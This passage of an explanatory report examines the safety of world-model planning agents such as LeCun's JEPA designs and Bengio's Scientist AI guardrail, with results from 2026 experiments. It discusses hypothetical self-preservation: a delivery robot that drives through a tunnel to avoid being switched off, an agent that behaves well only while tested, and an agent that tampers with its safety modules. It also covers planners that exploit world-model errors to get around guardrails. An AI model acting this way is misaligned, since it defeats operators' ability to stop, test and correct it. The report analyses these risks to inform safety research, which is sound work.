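Zador objected that attacking people is a poor plan for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because they would fight back. That resistance makes k large in the formula. This is a good reason to expect quiet methods such as the tunnel before violent ones, but Russell wants to rule out the quiet methods too.

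LeCun's other safeguard is to change the objective when something goes wrong. He noted that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since competent people had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Changing the objective may be harder if the agent can predict the change. If a robot expects engineers to make it care less about deliveries, it will predict that it will make fewer of them, so its present cost function gives it a reason to prevent the change.

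Bengio suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk of an existential catastrophe.

### Could changes to the design or more testing help?

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a 2023 reply to Byrnes by AI safety writer Roman Leventov, proposes several changes to LeCun's design. One is an "Altruism Controller," a module that tracks how much social and self-interested terms each contribute to the agent's plans. Saving power might normally dominate the planning of a single arm movement, while people's happiness should dominate the plan for a day. If self-interested terms contributed an unusual amount to a plan, the module would make the agent reconsider or reconfigure itself.

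Leventov concedes that this module could fail and that the agent might tamper with it, as it might with the supposedly fixed intrinsic cost. The module might also miss the tunnel plan. That plan scores well because it makes the delivery more reliable, and the delivery benefits the customer, so the module could classify the motive as social.

He also suggests adding parts to the critic that check whether a plan follows sound ethics, science and reasoning, though he admits that people disagree about these subjects. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code would match this description, even if only one person's opinions counted. The objection is fair, because the proposal is meant to supply a missing formula.

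In a comment on Byrnes's post, Leventov suggested slowing the world model's learning so that people and safety modules could keep up. He thought the model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. Some current research is moving toward faster updates. The system in *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates its world model after every action, because a model that adapts makes better plans in unfamiliar conditions.

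Ivan Vendrov took a view closer to LeCun's in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*. He wrote that if this architecture became dominant, useful safety work would resemble today's work on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug a car's separate parts, but the parts interact in unexpected ways on real roads, so companies must keep investing heavily in testing and backup systems. Vendrov expected the modular design to make the agent easier to interpret, but he doubted that anyone could predict from its simple drives whether it would be safe. He thought its safety would depend mostly on the precautions its deployers took.

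Byrnes expects the networks to be extremely hard to interpret, though he thinks other approaches would be even worse. He is more hopeful about design. Designers can choose the agent's drives and training environment, so he thinks it is too early to call the agent's behavior unpredictable. In his view, the most important question is whether the agent is trying to cause a catastrophe, and precautions at deployment matter less.

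The comparison with cars and aircraft works best when the system can't predict what its testers will do. A jet's weak wing is just as weak during an inspection as in flight, but a capable planner might predict that bad behavior in a test would lead to a shutdown, and behave well until the test was over. Testers would then learn little about what it would do afterward.

### How planners exploit errors in their own models

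Even ordinary search can get around a planner's guardrails by exploiting mistakes in the world model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes several ways planning can go wrong. The designers may leave a hazard out of the cost function. They may include it, but the model may predict too low a cost. The planner may also ignore a warning that a prediction is unreliable. Each failure needs a different fix, and a better world model would not help with a hazard missing from the cost function.

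A safety limit on average harm can permit a few severe accidents as long as most trips are harmless. In one study that Wang and colleagues review, agents trained under safety constraints still broke them while learning.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, show why a search that uses gradient descent favors plans whose costs the model underestimates. Let ε(a) be the amount by which the model underestimates the true cost of an action sequence a:

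C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

To lower the predicted cost, the planner changes the actions in the direction

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. The first term on the right improves the plan, while the second increases how much the model underestimates the plan's cost. The second term can dominate when easy improvements run out.

Liu and colleagues saw this in a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze. The first 10 steps of the search improved the robot's actual results, but the next 80 improved only the predicted results, and by the end the gap between the two had nearly doubled. The researchers then tested whether the model could pick the best of eight plans. It succeeded 12% of the time with plans from the long search, about the same as chance, and 27% of the time with recorded movements from the training data. The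 model was therefore least useful for judging the plans that the search had optimized using its predictions.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search ruins a good plan. In one task, a simulated agent had to go through a door to reach a point in another room. After 11 rounds of search, 56% of the plans worked. After 30 rounds, only 39% did, although the predicted cost had kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

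The failures in the door task came from a mistake in the training data. An action moved the agent twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far the agent would go. The model's prediction error looked normal in ordinary testing, but the mistake led the search to produce plans with movements that were too large. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling the failed plans from the successful ones.

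These experiments measured missed goals, not injuries. But guardrails depend on the same predictions, so the search could choose a route that wrongly appears safe, just as it can choose one that wrongly appears short. Wang and colleagues warn that few studies trace a wrong prediction all the way to its consequences, so nobody knows how often this would cause accidents in real use.

Better engineering helps, as LeCun would expect. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the robot's movements from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose movements didn't match. Success on the door task rose from 39% to 76%. Correcting the training data raised it to 82%, and letting the original planner plan a second time, with shorter searches, raised it to 88%. *Stuck in Place* (2026) lists older remedies, such as models that estimate their own uncertainty and predictions that don't look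 as far ahead. The researchers could find and fix these errors because they could rerun the simulation after each failure, but a second attempt is less useful if the first has injured someone.

### Which objections apply to today's robots?

Narrow robots already exploit errors in their models. They also fail because of overlooked hazards, badly chosen limits and representations that leave out something important. A robot arm can hurt a person without any model of what people want, and LeCun's program of testing and repair is a reasonable response to that kind of danger.

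Byrnes's objections to the intrinsic cost don't apply yet to systems that only try to match a picture of the goal. His point about changing representations could apply sooner than the others if engineers add a fixed guardrail to a system whose encoder keeps learning.

Deliberately resisting shutdown requires much more: a world model that covers the people who might intervene, longer plans, some power over what those people do, and an objective that shutdown would interfere with. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a similar progression, from devices that only sense their surroundings to robots that plan, and then to agents with lasting memory and tools. Each added ability brings new risks without removing the old ones.

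A weak form of shutdown avoidance could appear earlier, though. Suppose a delivery company trains a world model on its robots' trip records, and robots that use the tunnel complete more deliveries because dispatchers can't switch them off there. The model could learn that the tunnel is reliable without representing dispatchers, and the planner would start to prefer the tunnel. Engineers who noticed the pattern could correct it, since this robot couldn't predict or prevent the correction. A far more capable agent might predict that engineers would notice and correct the pattern, and LeCun's plan doesn't yet include a guardrail that would reliably stop the agent from acting on that prediction.

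## Can an explicit world model reduce risk instead?

An explicit world model can reduce risk if people use it to check an agent's actions rather than to choose them. This works only if the model predicts harm accurately and something acts on its predictions. Yoshua Bengio leads a research program built on this idea. He wants a predictor with no goals and a separate program that blocks any action the predictor rates as too risky, whereas LeCun puts guardrails inside the agent's cost function.

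### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The paper uses "world model" more loosely than LeCun does, because its theories are sets of statements about causes and effects rather than a network that predicts the next state from the current one. But a user can ask what an action would lead to, so the two parts together can serve as an explicit world model.

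The system is supposed to keep every plausible theory in play. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is, and every extra bit of length halves the weight. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is then an average over theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

D is the data, T is a theory and Σ means a sum over all theories. Suppose two theories of a chemical reaction fit a factory's records equally well and are equally short. If the operator raises the temperature, the chance of fire is 40% under the first theory and zero under the second. The theories get equal weight, so the average is 20%. An ordinary network trained on the same records could match only the second theory, and its estimate would then be zero. Nobody can list every theory, so Scientist AI would use a neural network trained to approximate the average. As of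 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only state probabilities. It would also start afresh with each question, with no memory in which to store a plan.

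A model could still learn goals from its training data, because people with goals wrote most of it. A model that learns to continue their text may also learn to imitate their aims. Scientist AI would therefore treat the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether it is true.

Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop the idea, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Under the 2025 plan, researchers would first adapt an existing language model to estimate the risks of another system's actions. Later they would train a Scientist AI from scratch, to avoid starting from a model that imitates people.

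### What LawZero has proved

A predictor might become an agent by accident. If training rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, the system could learn to make the world easier to forecast. For example, predicting that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose to prevent this by training on a fixed set of data, so that the effects of releasing a forecast would never influence which version of the predictor training favors. They call this property consequence-invariance.

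Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance, and the paper's main theorem limits how likely that is:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If the possible predictors are sorted into groups whose members fit the training objective about equally well, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

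The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together. Suppose the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause severe harm. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 of them.

The paper gives this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, the mistakes would probably be far from independent, because a single misconception about depression could produce the same error in thousands of conversations. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in tests would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't show that it is small. The theorem follows from its assumptions in a few lines, so the safety case depends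 almost entirely on whether those assumptions hold.

The argument also leaves out misuse, harm from honest mistakes, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it, and experiments are still to come.

### From a prediction to a veto

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was above a threshold.

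A plain-language question about whether the dispatcher would lose the ability to stop the delivery robot might catch its plan to avoid a shutdown by driving through a tunnel. The safety program wouldn't need a formula that covers tunnels, and designers wouldn't have to foresee every trick, but the predictor would need information about radio signals and dispatchers.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If the threshold is 1% and a robot takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 0.9% risk, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 60%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 paper and leave open how to divide a limit on total risk among actions. Their rule also compares each action with doing nothing, which works only where doing nothing is safe. A robot halfway across a busy road, for example, may be in more danger if the guardrail stops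 it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors including Bengio, proposes a stronger safeguard than an estimate for each action. Its framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. For the delivery robot, the specification might forbid passing within a meter of a pedestrian, and the proof would have to cover every trip the robot could make.

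Such a proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the model describes the market square only on quiet days, a correct proof would not show that people there are safe on market day.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a neural network can't serve as the world model in a guardrail, because nobody has a usable theory of how it works. He compares it to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program might pass 120 tests and still get the next answer wrong. People trust a calculator because they understand its method and can prove it works for any two numbers. Worden therefore wants engineers to build the world model from explicit symbols or conventional software. He also wants it to cover people's social and mental lives, since AI can do harm there as well as in the physical world.

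Meeting both demands would be very hard. Engineers can write equations for a robot arm, but nobody has equations for how a dispatcher behaves, so proofs look most practical for narrow machines in controlled settings. A guardrail for a general-purpose agent would probably have to rely on a learned model of people's behavior, the kind of model Worden distrusts.

### Tests of predictive guardrails

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of the idea, with language models as both the agents and the predictors. Four models did simulated office work and household chores. They worked without a predictor, with one they could choose to consult, or with a gate that used the predictor to check proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision. In the main tests, the same model served as agent and predictor.

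The table gives the results for office work, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Safety" measures how well the agent followed the rules on tools, data and sharing information, and "completion" measures how much of the task it finished.

| Model | Safety, no predictor | Safety, optional advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no predictor | Completion, optional advice | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
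| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four models by 3 to 10 points, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. Optional advice made two of the models less safe. The agents consulted the predictor in only 25% to 47% of office runs. They usually changed their next action afterward, but they corrected at most 20% of unsafe actions.

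The gate was less useful for household chores. The share of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini. It fell for the other three models, most sharply for GLM, from 28% to 21%. With the gate, the systems also processed about six times as much text per office task as they did without a predictor, and three times as much per chore.

Wrong predictions explain part of this. Zhao and colleagues used recorded runs to test how well seven predictors could assess the risk of the current action and of actions up to five steps later. Overall accuracy was often high because most actions were harmless. If five actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but misses all five. Several predictors detected a much smaller share of the risky actions at later steps than at the current one.

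In one household run, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The predictor's suggested fix was to switch the strip off, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed it, and the run failed its safety check.

The researchers also tested whether better predictions would solve the problem. They ran each proposed office action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent and the gate an assessment of what actually happened. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with ordinary predictions to 82.4, so wrong predictions had been lowering its score. Qwen's score stayed at about 85 and GLM's at about 74, so accurate information about the next action wasn't enough for these two. Some of the remaining violations may have come from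 combinations of actions that looked harmless one at a time, which a check of single actions can't catch.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the predictor's verdict on whether an action was risky but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. Qwen and GLM became safer but completed less work, whereas Gemini did worse on both measures. This suggests that Qwen and GLM made little use of the explanations, and that most of their benefit came from the veto rather than from a better understanding of the danger.

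A useful guardrail has to stop dangerous actions and allow the rest, because an agent can also get a high safety score by doing very little. When the researchers reversed the predictor's verdicts, Gemini's safety score rose to 100 and its completion score fell to 4.7.

These failures were accidental, but *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can also deliberately mislead world models that check an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing Scientist AI's judgments with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that parts of a system that share data or internal representations can fail together. But independence alone didn't produce better results in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where the gate raised Qwen's safety score by 8 points when Qwen made its own predictions and by only 3 or 4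 when a predictor based on Gemini or DeepSeek made them.

### What happens when someone adds a goal?

The main objection to Bengio's proposal is that a good predictor becomes an agent once someone adds an objective and a planner. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate P(harm | a), the probability of harm if the agent takes action a, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A planner can use the same predictor to look for

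a* = arg max P(goal | a)

which is the action most likely to achieve a goal. As in LeCun's design, the planner is much easier to build than the predictor.

Bengio and his co-authors accept that this could happen. In their 2025 proposal, they describe how a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer, and feed the result into the next question. They also suggest that a Scientist AI converted into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for building safer agents.

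They answer that the source of the goal matters. A goal that developers add on purpose sits in ordinary code that people can read and audit, while one that a network picks up during training may be invisible. They would also use a second copy of Scientist AI to check questions and answers for danger, and they call for security measures, laws and international treaties to prevent misuse.

This is a good answer for a developer who wants to stay in control, because it removes one way an agent could acquire unwanted goals. But the added goal can still be badly chosen, and the planner can still exploit the predictor's errors, as it can in LeCun's design. The answer also does little to stop someone who steals the predictor and deletes the code around it. Bengio has warned that even a safe method could do damage "in the wrong hands for political reasons" (Fortune, 2026). LawZero has recruited a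 prominent board partly for this reason.

The overlap with dangerous research grows as the guardrail improves. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or the AI might get around it. To recognize that the tunnel plan prevents a shutdown, the predictor has to understand how dispatchers stop robots. A planner would need the same knowledge to find the tunnel plan. Predicting accurately, covering people as well as objects, and looking many steps ahead are therefore useful both for checking plans and for finding them.

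Other research mainly helps safety, such as work on defining harm, catching rare dangers and keeping a predictor free of hidden goals. Work on faster planners, lasting objectives and more power to act mainly makes agents more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. Calibrated uncertainty is harder to classify. A guardrail can use it to decide when to be cautious, but a planner can also use it to avoid plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

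Developers can limit misuse of a world model while keeping some of its benefit by restricting access. A company could keep its predictor on its own servers and let customers ask only how risky an action is. That would make it harder for them to build a general planner than if the company published the model. Someone who wanted to cause harm could still submit many actions and pick the one rated riskiest.

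## How far have the joint-embedding programs come?

The joint-embedding programs have built planners that can move a few familiar objects toward a goal a few seconds away, mostly in simulation. Their published results improved quickly in 2026, but none of the main systems plans over hours or predicts what people and institutions will do. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, had no product plans to discuss as of September 2026.

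### AMI Labs

LeCun launched AMI Labs in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. In March the company announced a seed round, a startup's first large investment, of $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It was reportedly the largest seed round ever raised by a European startup, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In early June the company had about a dozen staff and no product. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-technology company Nabla, runs it from Paris. By October it also had offices in New York, where Forlini interviewed LeCun. Its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures, according to HackerNoon's *world models are shaping the next frontier of ai*.

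LeCun's stated goal covers much of what a dangerous agent would need. According to Fortune (2025), he wants AI that understands how the physical world works, remembers things over long periods, reasons, and plans complicated series of actions. Fortune (2025) reported in November, before the company existed, that he had said such systems might take about a decade to mature. This fits his later remark at Brown University that five years might be enough, at best, to convince researchers they are on a good path.

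AMI Labs says little about what it will sell. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, cites remarks that Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president of world models, made on a conference panel in September 2026. He said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans in public. AMI Labs has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, and Nabla will get early access to its models. Even Physicl, which supplies data to world-model developers, knows little about what they will use the data for. The summary attributes this secrecy to a "dark forest" strategy, in which companies stay quiet because revealing their position would attract rivals.

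AMI Labs publishes research, and LeCun considers open source essential to progress in AI. But the 2026 papers on LeWorldModel, LeWAM and the other work below list affiliations with universities and other companies, not AMI Labs. They show what researchers can do with these methods in public, but not whether a company with $1 billion has gone further in private.

### A robot arm that plans one action ahead

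V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, was an early test of the approach on physical robots. Assran and colleagues trained the robot version on less than 62 hours of recordings, then ran it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings. They tried each task 10 times in each laboratory.

The arms always reached an empty target position. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. They picked up the cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of attempts, and did the same with the box in 65%. The main baseline was Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements without predicting their effects. On this last task, it succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box, even though the team had trained it further on the full collection of recordings from which they took the 62 hours.

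The robot did very little of the long-range planning, however. It planned only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. In the training recordings, an action lasted a quarter of a second. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The robot took four actions toward the first picture, ten toward the second and four toward the final goal. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the task would require longer planning without these pictures.

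Each action took 16 seconds to compute, so the 18 actions took almost five minutes. A second baseline, Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, took four minutes per action and failed every pick-and-place attempt. This result supports LeCun's argument that predicting an abstract summary is more useful than predicting pixels. But the V-JEPA 2 team adapted Cosmos for robot control themselves and knew of no earlier attempt. A team that specialized in Cosmos might have done better.

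The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. It had to infer from the picture which way "left" and "forward" were for the arm, and the arm's base was often out of view. The researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all their experiments.

### Small models and changed colors

LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues published in March 2026, made this kind of research much cheaper. It has 15 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with more than a billion for the robot version of V-JEPA 2. It trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and plans in less than a second. The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks: crossing between two rooms, reaching with a two-jointed arm, moving a cube with a robot arm, and pushing a T-shaped block into position (the standard Push-T test).

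They also checked whether the model had learned some basic physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, and much less when an object changed color.

In May 2026, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with LeWorldModel's, compared LeWorldModel with other systems. LeWorldModel succeeded on 94% of Push-T problems, compared with 92% for DINO-WM, which uses a large image encoder that other researchers had already trained, and 78% for PLDM, an earlier JEPA. On the cube task, LeWorldModel succeeded 72% of the time and DINO-WM 86%. A policy that imitated recorded actions and had no world model succeeded 84% of the time, so an explicit world model did not guarantee an advantage even on a simple task.

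In the same paper, the researchers then changed the appearance of Push-T. LeWorldModel solved only 50.8% of the problems in this harder test before anything was changed. Its success rate fell to 6% when they changed the background color, 22% when they changed the block's color, and 12% when they changed the block's shape. PLDM also started at 50.8% and fell at least as far in most cases, although changing the shape of the object that pushes the block didn't hurt it. DINO-WM's success rate fell less when colors changed, but it had started at 20%.

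A person pushing a block would hardly notice a new background, so the result suggests that these models had learned how Push-T looks as much as how pushing works. A model's prediction error was also a poor predictor of whether its plan would fail, because the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. An engineer therefore couldn't certify such a planner just by checking that its world model predicts accurately on average. Maes and colleagues conclude that better generalization may require both "architectural advances and systematic scaling."

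### What the training provably recovers

Another paper from May asks when this kind of training captures the true state of the world. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, imagine a world with hidden variables z, such as the angles of a robot's joints. A camera turns these variables into images in some complicated way, and the encoder sees only the images. From one moment to the next, each variable keeps part of its value and picks up some noise:

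z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × η

ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value persists, and η is random noise that follows a bell curve. LeJEPA is a method that trains the encoder to give neighboring images similar representations, and its SIGReg penalty keeps the representations spread out in a bell curve.

The proof depends on how strongly different functions of z correlate with themselves from one moment to the next. The correlation is ρ for a straight-line function, ρ² for a purely quadratic one and ρ³ for a cubic one. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any curved distortion of the variables therefore makes neighboring representations less similar, which the training penalizes. The best possible encoder recovers the original variables, though it may rotate them. A rotation loses no information, but the first number in the representation might then be a mixture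 of two joint angles.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that a planner working with the rotated variables finds the same plans as one that knows the true variables, provided its objective doesn't change under rotation, as with distance to a goal. Guardrails usually don't meet this condition. For example, a penalty for driving too close to a pedestrian depends on a few particular variables, and engineers would first have to work out which mixture of numbers represents them. *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up from October, aims to recover each variable separately, which would make such guardrails easier to write.

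The guarantee is also narrower than the claim that a JEPA learns a world model. Within the class of worlds the paper considers, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a bell curve. The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a bell curve, a linear formula recovered about 95% of the variation in the angles from the representation. When they used recordings of the arm pursuing goals, the best result was about 80% for each joint. With neighboring frames, the formula recovered 71% of the variation for one joint and almost none for the other.

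This matters for a company that hopes to learn from factories and hospitals, because people and machines there pursue goals instead of moving at random. The theorem also covers only the representation of states. It doesn't cover how actions change those states, which is the part that makes something a world model under LeCun's own definition. Klindt and colleagues note that the system must still learn this part, and they leave guarantees for it to future work.

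### What "long-horizon" means

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) reports large improvements over LeWorldModel. Average success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on contact-rich tasks, in which a robot must touch and move things, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long-horizon tasks. LeWAM also produced about 52 plans a second, compared with fewer than two.

LeWAM trains one network, with about 17 million parameters, both to predict the next state, as LeWorldModel does, and to propose actions similar to those in its training recordings. The planner starts from these proposals instead of random actions and improves them with a few steps of gradient descent. Fu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of ten simulated tasks, using about 236 hours of data in total.

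Much of the improvement seems to come from the proposed actions. Across four tasks, the policy succeeded in an average of 86.7% of attempts without planning. Planning raised the success rate further, for example by 14.7 percentage points on Push-T. In LeCun's terms, a good part of LeWAM's success comes from Mode 1, which acts without looking ahead.

In the "long-horizon" tests, the goal picture comes from 100 steps later in a recording, which is 10 seconds in Push-T and 5 seconds in the other three tasks. The shorter tests use a picture from 25 steps later, or 1.25 to 2.5 seconds. The table shows the percentage of goals each system reached.

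| Task | Length of 100 steps | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 10 seconds | 68.7 | 2.7 | 94.7 | 43.3 |
| Cube | 5 seconds | 100 | 4.0 | 100 | 82.0 |
| Scene | 5 seconds | 44.7 | 36.0 | 82.7 | 56.0 |
| Puzzle | 5 seconds | 10.0 | 0.7 | 74.0 | 3.3 |

The average of 46.2% combines very different results across tasks. LeWAM still moved the cube correctly in 82% of the longer tests. In Puzzle, a robot arm presses buttons whose states depend on one another, so it has to work out which ones to press. Success on Puzzle fell from 74% to 3.3% when the goal was about five seconds away instead of about one. LeWAM extended planning much more for smooth movements than for steps that depend on each other.

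The task names can also make the short tests sound harder than they are. LeWAM passed 94.7% of the ToolHang tests, but the goal picture showed the scene only 1.25 seconds ahead, while a full demonstration of hanging up the tool lasts 24 seconds on average. A robot that did nothing passed 22.7% of these tests. In the cube task, doing nothing passed 42.7% of the tests under the original scoring rule, because the cube had often hardly moved by the time of the goal picture. Fu and colleagues changed the rule to also require the gripper to be in the right place, which reduced the figure to 2.7%.

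On physical robots, LeWAM did about as well as existing methods. It succeeded in 33% of 90 attempts at three tasks, compared with 39% for Diffusion Policy, which imitates demonstrations, and 29% for π0.5, a much larger model that combines vision, language and action. LeWAM used only its policy in these tests, which also imitates demonstrations, so the results don't show whether its planner works outside simulation.

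Nvidia researchers published a different model, also called LeWAM, in the same month. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* that a planner that searches freely over actions exploits errors in the world model, as other planners do. Their system did better when the search could only steer the policy's proposals. Fu and colleagues similarly penalize plans that stray far from the proposed actions. This probably makes a planner more predictable, but it also discourages plans unlike anything in its training data. If future planners keep this restriction, they may be safer and less inventive than the agents Byrnes worries about.

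### Distance from a dangerous agent

The joint-embedding systems score low on all five counts introduced earlier: breadth of prediction, planning length, lasting objectives, learning after deployment, and the power to act. Some of these gaps look much easier to close than others.

How much power these systems have to act depends mostly on engineering and business decisions. The published systems control robot arms on a table or objects in a simulator, and no test gave them money or network access. A customer could connect a better version to a production line without new research. Fu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that physical deployment "requires independent safety mechanisms," so they don't treat the planner's own cost function as sufficient protection.

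A lasting objective would also take little code, since a program could keep giving the planner new goals. LeWAM, like the earlier systems, only tries to match a picture, and many goals are hard to express that way, such as "keep the factory running" or "don't deceive the customer." Assran and colleagues suggest connecting world models to language models so that people can state goals in words. That would move the field toward the hybrid systems that make premise 2 of the relocation claim uncertain.

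Learning after deployment has begun in a limited form. LeWorldModel and LeWAM keep their world models fixed while they plan, whereas AdaJEPA updates its model after every action. Adapting to a new surface or a heavier object looks like a problem engineers can solve step by step. Learning a new skill after deployment and remembering it for months is much harder. AMI Labs names persistent memory as one of its aims, but none of these systems can retain a new skill that way.

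The narrow range of what these models can predict is a more serious gap. V-JEPA 2 came closest to predicting people in a test on home cooking videos, where it had to guess what the cook would do one second later. With five guesses, its best version included the correct action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system. This is progress, but guessing that someone is about to wash a sink is far from predicting how a dispatcher would respond to a lie. Accuracy also fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

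More data would probably help, and Fu and colleagues want to train on many tasks and robots at once. Video alone may not be enough, because it doesn't show what a person believes or what a contract requires. The failures with changed colors suggest that even modeling the physical world may need better methods as well as larger models. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, a survey from September 2026, treats it as an open question whether predicted futures improve control in unfamiliar conditions and over long periods.

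Planning length is the other large gap. A week-long plan is about 60,000 times as long as the longest goals in the LeWAM tests. Faster search alone won't close that gap, because prediction errors also accumulate. Maes and colleagues say that LeWorldModel's planning "remains restricted to short horizons," and they propose planning in layers. Fu and colleagues suggest that a higher-level planner could set subgoals for LeWAM.

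H-JEPA's layers helped its simulated robot through a maze, but mazes have convenient subgoals because each one can be a place along the route. In Puzzle, a useful subgoal is a particular combination of buttons, which may look no closer to the goal than the one before it. A system trying to earn money or get around a safety inspection would face many more subgoals of that kind, and none of these papers shows how a JEPA would discover them.

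## Are the other world-model companies and laboratories building agents?

Some are, but most of what these companies and laboratories offer is a scene or simulation in which a person or another program chooses the actions. Google DeepMind is the main exception, since it builds both simulators and agents that can practice in them. One of these agents, SIMA 2, plays 3D games and runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category in the relocation claim.

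### One name for several products

LeCun said on a podcast in 2026 that "world model" was quickly becoming a buzzword, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Overworld, a small startup in Rhode Island, uses the term for video-game settings that adapt as a character moves through them.

Li's division of world models into renderers, simulators and planners comes from World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), which bases it on a loop from textbooks on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). An agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a partial view of that state, called an observation. Renderers output observations, simulators output states and planners output actions. Any system that chooses actions counts as a "planner", even if it never compares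 alternatives. The essay's example of a renderer is a video model that makes a drone shot of a city, where the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart if someone tries to drive through the streets.

To judge risk, we also need to know who chooses the actions.

| Product | Main output | Who chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Marble and Atlas (World Labs) | 3D scenes | A person, or software that uses the scene |
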